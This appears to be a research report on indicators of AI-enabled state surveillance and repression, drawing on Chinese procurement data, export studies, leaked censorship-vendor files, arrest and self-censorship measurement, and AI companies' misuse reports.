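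One camera system can generate an invitation, a correction and an award, so counting every notice would overstate the number of purchases. The researchers therefore also made a narrower set of 22,061 notices of awarded contracts. Keywords can also cause errors. For example, the Chinese word in the name of the "Safe Cities" programme also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names. The richest evidence is in the attachments to about 7,000 notices. Some attachments are hundreds of pages long, and a few hundred explain in detail why officials wanted the equipment.

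The number of surveillance notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent from 2010 to 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, and authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. Part of this growth may have come from more offices posting their notices online. Dividing surveillance notices by all notices on the website would partly correct for this. The purchases are also weak evidence of how well the equipment works. ChinaFile's main report describes coordination between the systems as partial and their effectiveness as uncertain.

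Job adverts can fill some of the gaps in tender records. If a police office advertises for someone to write instructions for a language model and check its output, it probably has such a model or expects to get one soon, even if no tender mentions it. Researchers can sort adverts by employer, place, date and duties, much as they sort tenders.

Chinese tenders are hard to find, and some have disappeared. Only 176 of the notices came from Xinjiang, although the authorities were building an especially extensive surveillance system there. ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted notices after news reports drew attention to them. The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022) describes bid documents scattered across web pages that are hard to search and often vanish quickly, even though the law requires agencies to publish the documents.

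Neither account shows that tenders have become harder to see since then, because neither includes data on how many disappear. A program could measure this by saving every new notice and checking a month later whether it was still online. Suppose 5 percent of police notices disappear within a month in one year and 20 percent in the next, while the figure for schools and hospitals stays at 3 percent. Officials would be hiding police purchases in particular, and the rise would itself be a warning sign.

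### Whether protests lead to purchases

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses Chinese government contracts to test whether local authorities buy face recognition in response to unrest and whether it then prevents further unrest. The economists compared almost three million contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that work on face recognition, and found 28,023 contracts between these companies and public security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

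Data on unrest came from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. Beraja and colleagues counted protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They assigned each event and each contract to a quarter of the year and to a prefecture, an administrative area between a county and a province. They then estimated this equation:

AI(i, t+1) = β·Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t)·X(i) + error

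- AI(i, t+1) is the amount of face recognition that the police in prefecture i buy in the quarter after t.
- Unrest(i, t) is the number of events there in quarter t.
- α(t) absorbs changes that affect the whole country in the same quarter, such as a new national programme.
- γ(i) absorbs permanent differences between prefectures, such as being a large city.
- X(i) stands for local conditions, including economic output, population and government revenue, whose influence may change over time.
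- β is the quantity of interest, the link between unrest and later purchases.

The estimate of β is about 0.20, measured in standard deviations (typical distances from the average). This means that about 18 more events in one quarter go with roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next. The average prefecture had 2.4 events and 1.7 such contracts a quarter, so it takes a very large outbreak to change purchases noticeably. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, rose most in the quarter after it, and then fell back, which suggests that officials were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

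### Using weather to identify the cause

A third factor could still drive both unrest and purchases. A factory closure, for example, might cause protests and also lead a worried mayor to buy cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects protest but gives the police no other reason to buy software. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm might keep people at home in one prefecture while people in a similar prefecture demonstrate. If the second prefecture buys more face recognition in the next quarter, the protest is a likely cause, because the storm arrived by chance.

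The researchers had 18 weather measurements, which can be combined in many ways. To avoid picking a convenient combination by hand, they used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps the most useful predictors and drops the rest. The top predictor it selected was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Using only the unrest that the weather predicted, they estimated an effect on purchases of 0.35 to 0.38, larger than the simple estimate.

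Other police purchases and hiring are consistent with this account. After unrest, police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images the software needs. A year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. These hiring figures are a rare measurement of AI reducing the labour needed for repression, and researchers could track them wherever police publish recruitment data.

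### Whether the purchases reduce protest

Comparing protests in places with more and less face recognition would be misleading, because the police buy most of it where protests are common. Beraja and colleagues instead examined how strongly prefectures reacted to weather that favours protest, depending on how much face recognition their police had already bought. Their main result, again in standard deviations, is approximately:

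Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × earlier purchases

In a prefecture with average earlier purchases of face recognition, the effect of favourable weather on unrest is 0.92. One standard deviation more face recognition reduces that effect by a quarter, to 0.69. The reduction applies only to the extra unrest that favourable weather brings, so the study does not show that face recognition prevents a quarter of all protests.

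Two comparisons help to isolate the effect of AI. Cameras alone did not reduce later unrest, but cameras and face recognition together cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. Face recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as banks, hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. This counts against the idea that well-run prefectures simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

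In the two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, the companies released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Around half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues argue that police contracts give companies data and money to build better products, which in turn strengthen the government. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

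### Doubts about the Chinese results

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest. The second result's estimate of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.12, so it only narrowly differs from zero, although the evidence is somewhat stronger in versions that control for population. The comparison with other public bodies is also uncertain. The estimate for those bodies is 0.04, and if the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could produce fairly often.

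One weakness of the weather method is that weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, and LASSO selected no weather variable as a predictor of purchases unless it was combined with unrest elsewhere. The method also divides the data at random, and the published estimates use only one division. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 random divisions, the median estimate of the effect on purchases was 0.24, which is still positive but much closer to the simple estimate of 0.20 than to the headline figure.

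Even if the weather is random, earlier purchases of face recognition are not, and police who buy it may also recruit more informers or visit more activists. Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations, including police hiring, past unrest and the career prospects of local leaders. None explained the result, but such checks cannot cover methods that leave no record.

The data on both purchases and unrest are imperfect. The study identifies purchases by supplier, and the suppliers include camera makers such as Hikvision, so some contracts may have had little to do with AI. The unrest data depend on news coverage, so if the police become better at keeping protests out of the press, protests will appear to fall. Beraja and colleagues cite research that found little censorship of local unrest, and their results were similar for events of different sensitivity. But King and colleagues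 found that censors deleted posts about protests more than almost anything else. The study also reports 9,267 unrest events in total, although its average of 2.4 per prefecture per quarter implies almost 20,000.

The effects may also weaken as people learn to hide their views. Anastasopoulos and Lian stress this limit, though it matters more for software that reads posts than for software that recognises faces. These contracts end in 2019, so a study of language models would need new data.

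Unrest comes first, surveillance purchases follow within about three months, and any reduction in protest comes later. A purchase can therefore warn that protest will become harder, but a forecaster who already tracks protests will learn less from it than its timing suggests.

### Exports of surveillance technology

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the same four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), extended the question to other countries. Trade statistics have no category for AI, so they assembled a dataset from news reports and company announcements. They began with 1,300 sources that Feldstein had gathered for an index of AI surveillance. A program extracted the buyer, seller and year from each source, and at least one research assistant checked the result. Only 313 of the sources described a deal between countries. Searches covering many more companies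 brought the total to 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries.

China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China's deals leaned toward autocracies and weak democracies, which averaged 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States. Mature democracies averaged 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States. China's sales of other advanced technology did not lean toward autocracies in this way.

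Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years with more unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points, although the lower estimate is only weakly significant. The chance did not rise in the years before the unrest, in mature democracies, or for purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed the same pattern, which suggests that governments were strengthening their means of coercion in general.

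Elections became less fair and competitive in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Beraja and colleagues think both may result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not call the purchases the cause. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline. One of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

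The dataset includes only publicly disclosed deals. The researchers found companies announcing sales to repressive governments, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, but the most sensitive contracts are the least likely to appear in a press release. The researchers found prices for only about 5 percent of the deals.

### The AI Global Surveillance Index

The export data start from Feldstein's index, which uses public sources to record which governments have acquired AI surveillance. The first edition covered 176 countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*. The latest update, Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, lists such systems in 97 of 179 countries. Public face recognition was the most common, in 78 countries, followed by data-driven policing in 69, "smart" or "safe" city platforms in 64, and social media surveillance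 in 38.

Critics of the index usually object that it counts lawful and abusive uses alike. Feldstein acknowledges this limit, which any index based on purchases would share. There is also a case for counting lawful systems, because governments can later repurpose them, as Moscow did with its metro cameras.

The objection rules out using the index as a warning sign, because it would flag more than half of the world's countries. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) counts 52 democracies among the 97 countries. Feldstein is more concerned about "swing states", which are weak democracies and governments that mix democratic and autocratic features. Of 67 such states, 44 had AI surveillance. Purchases are most useful for predicting what will happen in these countries, where courts and the press can still resist but may not be able to for long.

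A surveillance system may also be ineffective once installed. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed level or rose over the next several years. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater", meant to intimidate. Such equipment might still discourage protest, which crime figures would not measure.

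The index has only a yes-or-no entry for each type of technology, so it does not show repeat purchases by the same government. Its last update was in March 2022, several months before chatbots became widely available. Its editors could make it more useful for early warning by publishing the date of each purchase and adding a column for the legal conditions on the technology's use.

### The Geedge leak

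Leaked files can reveal sales that neither buyer nor seller wanted to announce. On 11 September 2025, activists released more than 500 gigabytes of internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of China's Great Firewall. News organisations and campaign groups had already worked on the material for a year, according to heise online's *China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries*.

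The company's main product is a gateway that telecom operators install to inspect a country's internet traffic. It can block websites and VPNs, spy on individual users and insert malicious software into their traffic. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* lists pilots and installations in Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan, as well as in Xinjiang and Fujian in China. The files also mention another foreign customer that the investigators could not identify.

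The documents show the scale of some installations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* summarises allegations by the campaign group Justice For Myanmar that Geedge and 13 telecom providers and partners helped the military government monitor about 33.4 million users in real time, with equipment in 26 data centres. No tender or press release in the export data is nearly as detailed.

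A new surveillance contract may replace existing capacity instead of adding to it. Feldstein recorded that Pakistan's government paid 18.5 million dollars for a system from the Canadian company Sandvine to monitor internet traffic. Amnesty International USA reports that Sandvine withdrew in 2023 and the authorities replaced its technology with Geedge's. Counting contracts would show two purchases, although the second partly replaced the first. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the country's surveillance and censorship equipment to companies in Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, China, Canada and the United States, so watching Chinese exports alone would miss much of the supply.

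A filter can perform every function on this list with hand-written rules, so the leak is strong evidence of surveillance capacity but weak evidence about AI. It also came after the equipment was already running. Its best use may be to check other indicators. For example, if the files give the date of an installation in Kazakhstan, researchers can look for a change in OONI's test results in the same weeks.

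### Removing legal limits as an indicator

A purchase of surveillance technology is more worrying when nothing limits its use, so changes in the law should be a separate indicator. Four kinds of legal change matter most for AI.

| Legal change | Why it matters more with AI | Legitimate reason a government might give |
|---|---|---|
| Police no longer need a warrant | Software can run thousands of searches, and no judge's time limits them | A terrorist attack calls for speed |
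| Operators must keep records for longer | Software can search old material that nobody had time to read | Fraud often comes to light years later |
| Agencies may join their databases | Software can match a person's travel, tax and phone records | Citizens fill in fewer forms |
| Platforms must remove content automatically | The law itself requires software to judge posts | Images of child abuse spread quickly |

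Changes in retention law and in technology can reinforce each other. Suppose the invented city may keep the 10,000 posts it collects each day for 30 days, and a new law extends this to three years. The archive grows from 300,000 posts to about 11 million, which one officer would need some 60 years to read. Without a language model, the extension adds little beyond keyword searches over a longer period. With one, the office can ask which residents have criticised the governor since 2023.

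The rule on automatic removal is the most AI-specific of the four because it mentions the technology or sets deadlines that only software can meet. The other three would look the same if a government planned to use ordinary databases, but they are still useful warning signs when combined with a purchase.

To build the indicator, lawyers in each country could record every change to these rules, noting whether it loosens or tightens a limit and when the government proposed it, passed it and brought it into force. An indicator that recorded only loosening would miss cases where governments added limits. For example, the United States passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 after officials had monitored civil rights activists and protesters, and Portland, Oregon, later banned face recognition.

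A bill can give opponents long notice, such as eleven months if a ministry publishes it in February and it takes effect the following January. The wording can matter a great deal, as when Russia's parliament changed the FSB's "requests" for mobile shutdowns to "demands". Some limits disappear without a new law because a supplier can leave them out of the software, as with an interception platform for Mali that had no warrant check.

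New internet laws can be a useful warning sign even in autocracies where officials ignore the law. Su (2025), in *When Do Nondemocracies Legalize Online Information Control?*, compared how long such governments went before adopting restrictive internet laws. They were more likely to adopt one when they already had a strong capacity to regulate the internet and faced growing street protests, and some used the Covid-19 pandemic as an opportunity. They used these laws alongside illegal methods rather than in place of them. A new law in an autocracy may therefore show that the government already has the means to enforce it, which makes the warning later but more reliable.

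The same table should include democracies. Thirteen British police forces use face-recognition vans, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. For each system, the table should show who approves a search, how long the police keep the images, and whether they may add faces from a demonstration. If a British government dropped one of these limits, the table should record the change as it would for Serbia or Kazakhstan.

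### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's conditions can also limit surveillance. In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over the terms of the company's contract. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these exceptions, the Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

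The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, that the Department had no interest in it, and that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The objection to company control does not depend on the claims about surveillance. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a supplier that can veto one lawful use could also veto another that most people support. Armed forces also have reason to avoid depending on a tool whose maker may object in the middle of an operation.

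Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population. If Amodei is right, a promise to stay within the law allows much more surveillance than it appears to.

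The effect of Anthropic's exception therefore depends largely on whether existing law already forbids the surveillance that AI has made practical. If it does, the exception would not restrict the Department any further in practice, and the dispute is about who decides which uses are allowed. If it does not, the exception might be the only rule against such surveillance. The phrase "all lawful purposes" also ties the contract to future law, so a court or Congress could widen the permitted uses without a renegotiation.

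Neither side's argument is evidence that the Department used Claude to monitor people for their politics. In an indicator of legal limits, the dispute counts as an attempt to remove a restriction, as would a similar demand from a ministry in an autocracy. It should carry modest weight, because a customer that dislikes one company's terms can choose another supplier or an open-weight model.

### Which records are public early enough

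The time between a record's publication and the system's first use varies widely. The estimates below are rough and cover only countries that publish such records.

| Record | Typical timing | Can it single out AI? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft law | Months before use | Rarely, unless it requires automation | Decrees and secret rules |
| Tender | Months before use | Yes, if it describes the software | Classified or deleted notices |
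| Contract award | Weeks to months before use | Sometimes, from the supplier's name | Purchases inside larger contracts |
| Job advert | Shortly before or after use begins | Often, from the duties | Staff whom a contractor employs |
| Company announcement | Before or after installation | Sometimes, but companies exaggerate | Sales that both sides keep quiet |
| Leaked files | Usually after use begins | Yes, in detail | Depends on a leak |
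| Published index | Often years later | Depends on its categories | Purchases since the last update |

Of these signs, only tenders and draft laws regularly appear early enough for courts, journalists or opposition parties to act. ICE's plan for continuous social media monitoring became public while the agency was still looking for contractors, and the press obtained the planning document for Russia's AI traffic filter months before the system was finished. Both records were useful as warnings because they described a purpose as well as a product, which a tender for "data services" would not have done.

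The early records are also the easiest to remove, so researchers have to save them the day they appear. Even a complete archive would miss a police office that runs a language model through a cloud contract its city signed years ago, because there would be no new tender. The company providing the model might be the only outsider that could notice the office had started sending the model posts about the governor.

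## Arrests, protest and self-censorship

Arrests may be the plainest sign that a government is using its new tools against critics, but a low number of arrests doesn't rule this out. Successful control can reduce arrests, because people become too frightened to speak and the police have fewer critics to arrest.

### Why falling arrests are ambiguous

Suppose that in each of two cities, 1,000 residents a year publicly call for protest and the police arrest 100 of them. In the second year, both police forces start using a language model, find far more of these residents, and each force arrests 400. In the first city, the police keep using the model and residents learn to keep quiet. In the second city, a new governor restrains the police from the third year on, and residents start to speak more freely.

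| Year | Arrests in each city | First city: callers | First city: chance of arrest | Second city: callers | Second city: chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 400 | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 40% |
| 3 | 300 | 600 | 50% | 1,200 | 25% |
| 4 | 150 | 250 | 60% | 1,500 | 10% |
| 5 | 70 | 100 | 70% | 2,000 | 3.5% |

The two cities' arrest figures are identical, and by the fifth year they are lower than before either city had the model. But a caller in the first city is now 20 times as likely to end up in custody as one in the second. Somebody who saw only the arrest figures would miss this difference and conclude that both cities had become freer. The arrest count gives a useful warning only in the second year, when it jumps.

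Dividing arrests by the number of people who speak out would show the difference between the cities. Experts who answer the V-Dem survey question on arrests give a rough estimate of this ratio. Outsiders can rarely calculate it, because censors delete many calls to protest before anyone counts them.

### Digital repression and protest across countries

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright tested whether protest declines when a dictatorship increases its digital repression. They combined six of the Digital Society Project's ratings into one index and compared each regime with itself from 2001 to 2017, using the previous year's index to predict protest. The delay matters because experts who rate a country after an uprising may let the uprising influence their scores.

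In an average year, a dictatorship had a 58 percent chance of at least one anti-government protest with 50 or more participants. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than one standard deviation, lowered that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points. It was also associated with 6 to 10 percent less protest on a measure based on the number of events. These effects are modest but consistent with the Chinese finding that police purchases of face recognition reduce unrest.

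Violence did not fall along with protest. Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings increased in the same years as digital repression. This supports the idea that digital repression helps police choose their victims, rather than replacing violence by letting governments stop protests early. In Egypt, for example, the authorities installed spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. However, V-Dem's experts score both digital repression and violence, so news of a single crackdown could worsen both scores.

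The link between digital repression and regime survival is much weaker. Across regimes, each additional unit of digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, from a baseline of 3.7 percent. This result disappeared under other standard statistical methods, and when the researchers compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, which is few for such a test.

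None of this evidence separates AI from other methods of digital control. The index also covers internet shutdowns and website filtering, which do not require machine learning, and the data end five years before chatbots became widely available.

### Surveillance and political arrests in China

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) explains why better information might lead to more arrests. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has to use welfare and public services to keep everybody content. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Political arrests should therefore rise, and welfare spending should grow more slowly.

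To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and later to street cameras. Counties received it at different times, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences design:

Effect = (change in counties with the system) − (change in the other counties over the same years)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country, such as a crackdown. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the cameras. Their arrest figures moved almost identically in the years before the cameras arrived, which supports that assumption.

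Counties that had completed the first phase by 2005 spent 11.6 percent more on public security than they otherwise would have. A second method, which accounts for the previous year's spending, puts the increase at 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Welfare spending grew more slowly in these counties than elsewhere.

Xu measured arrests using 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, recorded in a database kept by a US congressional commission. Police made about 13 such arrests a year per 100 counties (0.13 in the average county). In the 660 or so counties that piloted the camera systems, the cameras added nine or ten arrests a year per 100 counties (about 0.095 per county). The increase remained when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

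By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the others had closed, so anyone who began comparing them that year would have seen no effect of surveillance. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. The other counties may also have caught up by installing their own cameras. As with the two invented cities, the same data could have different causes.

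The study measures databases, identity checks and cameras together, and the police added face recognition to them only later. The database of detentions also includes only those that human rights groups heard about.

### Arrests for something else

Counts of political arrests miss critics whom the police charge with ordinary crimes. *Disguised Repression*, by Pan, Xu and Xu, shows why a government might prefer such charges. In 2022 the researchers asked 1,065 people in China to read about an unnamed online critic of the government. One group was told of no punishment. The others read that the critic had received three years in prison for spreading harmful information, soliciting prostitutes or evading taxes.

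Respondents who read about a prostitution or tax evasion charge thought less of the critic than those who read about the political charge. They were also more supportive of the arrest and less willing to speak up for the critic. The prostitution charge may have increased self-censorship among respondents who sometimes criticised policy online, but Pan and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

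The researchers then examined 13.7 million Weibo posts that mentioned 28 real critics, most of whom the authorities arrested in a 2013 crackdown. The share of posts supporting the critic rose from 42 to 58 percent after arrests on political charges and fell from 40 to 28 percent after arrests on nonpolitical charges. The type of charge was not random, since critics with more followers were more likely to face a nonpolitical one.

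Disguised repression, which means charging critics with non-political crimes, works best when the charge is true, but finding a real offence has taken a lot of time. Software that can search a critic's tax, travel and bank records would shorten the search. Arrests on political charges could then fall while critics were in as much danger as before.

Researchers can detect politically motivated charges by comparing how often critics and similar non-critics are charged. Suppose they follow 200 business owners who criticise the government and 200 similar owners who never mention politics. If 12 of the critics face tax charges within a year and only two of the others do, chance is an unlikely explanation. Critics may cheat on their taxes more often, but that probably would not explain a gap that first appears in the year the police buy new software.

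### Face recognition in Moscow and the missing paper trail

Detentions linked to Moscow's metro cameras are among the best-documented cases of a specific AI tool leading to an arrest. Such cases tend to become known when a detainee or lawyer learns that a camera was involved and tells someone, such as OVD-Info, a Russian group that records political detentions and helps detainees. The true number of cases is therefore probably higher than the known number.

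There seems to be no published count of how often court or police records name the AI tool police used. Police may not have to name it. In Nikolay Glukhin's case, the European Court of Human Rights noted that Russian law did not require officers to record their use of face recognition. If researchers read 500 case files and found no mention of face recognition, they would learn only that officers rarely record it.

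The timing of arrests is a more practical clue. Without cameras, police mostly detain protesters on the spot. With face recognition, they can let a crowd go home and arrest people over the following days, or stop known activists at a metro gate before a demonstration. If the share of protest arrests made away from the protest rose from 5 to 40 percent soon after a city installed face recognition, the software would be a plausible cause. Police can also identify people from phone records or by looking through photographs, so the comparison needs figures from before the installation. Groups that record the time and place of each detention could publish this share without access to police files.

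### Counting protests while censors delete the evidence

The China Dissent Monitor, run by Freedom House, relies partly on social media to find protests, so censorship can make protest appear to fall, though it does not always do so. Freedom House (2024) counted 655 events in the first quarter of 2024, 21 percent more than a year earlier, although posts about protest on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had become scarcer. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* reports 5,343 events for 2025, a 44 percent rise.

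Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) reports 846 dissent events in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year before. In February, China's internet regulator had ordered platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin then fell by half, and says censorship probably caused much of the drop in events.

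Censorship may not explain all of it, because losing half the posts can remove fewer than half the protests. If censors remove each post independently with 50 percent probability, a protest that appears in one post has a 50 percent chance of vanishing from the record, compared with 3 percent for a protest that appears in five. The loss is larger when censors target a protest, because they will remove all its posts together. Publishing the number of posts found for each protest would help outsiders judge how many protests are missing.

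A high protest count does not prove political freedom either. Homeowners led 36 percent of the protests in that quarter, a record share according to Freedom House (2026), and many of their disputes were with property managers over fees. People may feel safe enough to protest against a property manager but still stay silent about the Party. A warning system should therefore count protests about political rights separately from those about money.

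The Monitor publishes quickly for this kind of data, releasing its figures for April to June 2026 on 16 July. But Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* page lists no issue between November 2024 and October 2025, and a gap that long could hide the start of a change.

### How researchers measure hidden fear

Asking people whether they are afraid will not help much if they are hiding their opinions. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their individual views. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other sees the same four plus "I support the president". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them.

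If the first group's average is 2.10 and the second's is 2.75, about 65 percent of people support the president. If 85 percent say they do when asked directly, the 20-point gap is an estimate of the share of people who pretend to support the president. A widening gap would be a sign of growing fear.

List experiments need large samples. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the estimate of 65 percent has a margin of error of about nine points. For a change between two such surveys, the margin is about 12 points, so a rise in the gap from 20 to 30 points could easily be due to chance. The method is therefore better for checking a suspicion every few years than for giving early warning.

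Refusals to answer survey questions are simpler to track. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. About a third, chosen at random, read a reminder that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. The share of sensitive questions they answered was about three percentage points lower than in the control group. Assuring another group that encryption protected their answers made no measurable difference.

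The reminder reduced answers by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media but by only 0.9 points among the rest. Karpa argues that well-informed people know better which subjects are dangerous. Ong (2019), in *Online Repression and Self-Censorship*, found a related pattern among 10,216 respondents in eight Southeast Asian countries. Politically engaged social media users with higher incomes were less likely to express political opinions, but only in the countries with the most severe online repression.

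Ong's result is a correlation from a single round of surveys, so it cannot show that repression silenced anyone. Together with the Kazakh experiment, it suggests looking first at the people most likely to lead a protest, because a national average could barely change even after they had gone quiet.

A small reaction to a reminder of surveillance does not prove that people feel safe, because a reminder adds nothing where everybody already assumes the police are reading. Surveys should therefore also report each year how many people in the control group skip sensitive questions, compared with neutral ones. They should include the refusal rate as well, since the most frightened people may refuse the whole survey.

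Data on demand for VPNs and other circumvention tools are available daily, but demand can rise with censorship even when nobody is more afraid, because people often start using these tools when a site they like disappears. A later fall in demand could mean that users fear punishment, that the censors have learned to block the tools, or that the government has unblocked the sites.

Changes in what people post are more informative if researchers follow the same accounts over time. For example, they could take 5,000 accounts that discussed politics last year and measure the political share of their posts each week. If that share halves while the accounts post as much as ever about football and food, people leaving the platform can't explain the drop. Researchers would have to save posts within seconds to distinguish posts that censors removed from posts that users never wrote. They would also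 have to check whether a major political event had just ended, since that could reduce political discussion too. Users deleting their own old posts is another sign of fear, provided the platform labels the posts it removes so that researchers can tell the two apart.

Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance makes people more compliant at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk. A recovery in political talk would therefore not necessarily mean that the police can see less.

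### Critics abroad

Domestic arrest figures capture little transnational repression because its targets have left the country. A government may instead threaten their relatives, break into their accounts or spread fabricated videos of them. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes a deepfake video that state-linked actors circulated in 2025 to discredit Rushan Abbas, who leads a Uyghur campaign group in the United States.

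People whose posts a foreign ministry feeds into a model may never find out, unlike victims of an open smear. ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026) warns that AI makes such abuses harder to detect. Harrison and Wisniak point out that reporting them is also dangerous. An exile with parents still in the home country may reasonably decide that going to the police in Berlin or Toronto is not worth the risk, and if they do report, the officer may file the case as ordinary harassment.

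Comparing two incomplete lists of victims can show roughly how many people are on neither. Suppose an exile organisation knows of 60 victims in a city, the police know of 40, and 12 people are on both lists. The police list then includes a fifth of the organisation's victims. If it also includes a fifth of all victims, there are about 200, of whom 112 are on neither list. The real number is probably higher, because the most frightened people avoid both the organisation and the police. Reports may rise after a new hotline opens only because more victims trust somebody enough to call.

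### Pairs that separate calm from fear

Each of these measures can improve for a bad reason, but some pairs are much harder to misread.

| Pair of measures | Genuine calm | Fear or hidden control |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests, and political posts by a fixed group of accounts | Arrests fall while posts hold steady or rise | Both fall |
| Support for the government in direct questions and in list experiments | The two agree | Direct answers are far more favourable |
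| Political charges, and all charges against known critics | Both fall | Political charges fall while others rise |
| Protests, and reports of torture | Both fall | Protests fall while torture rises |

Comparing arrests with posts is the most useful pairing for early warning because researchers can update it every week. In the invented cities, it would distinguish fear from freedom in the third year, when arrests fall in both but the number of callers drops to 600 in one and rises to 1,200 in the other. It can still mislead if people lose interest in politics for reasons other than fear. The slower list experiment helps here because frightened citizens have a reason to exaggerate their support for the president that bored citizens lack.

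## What AI companies' misuse reports show

Data on arrests and posts can show that people have become afraid, but not which software the police used to find them. A company that runs an AI model can sometimes tell from officials' requests that they are using it for this purpose. In February 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began publishing reports on users it had banned for misuse, and Anthropic publishes similar reports about Claude. Every case in these reports involves a language model, so they are more specific to AI than surveys or most purchase records. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can check only a small part of the evidence.

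### How a provider finds a case

Suppose the invented police office uses a commercial chatbot instead of its own model. Its first request, to translate a post from a minority language, looks like a request from any other customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of such requests, including translation and website building, which may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request alone. A provider can build a case from five kinds of evidence:

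1. Automatic flags. Software marks conversations that resemble known abuse. In one weapons case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), flagged content helped to link a user to Chinese military research.
2. Human investigation. Staff read the conversations and try to work out their purpose. Sometimes another company sends a tip, as OpenAI did before Anthropic found an operation that mass-produced political posts in Kenya.
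3. Language and working hours. These can contradict what users claim about themselves.
4. Links between accounts. Two accounts may share an internet address, an email address or the same unusual template.
5. Matches with public posts. If a user drafts a report about a new hashtag, investigators can search for that hashtag on social media.

Some clues about where an account's users come from are much stronger than others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company. Their users were active mostly during business hours in mainland China and wrote in simplified characters, which are common there, whereas people in Hong Kong normally use traditional ones. The characters are the better clue that the users were from the mainland, because Hong Kong is in the same time zone, but both clues are easy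 to fake.

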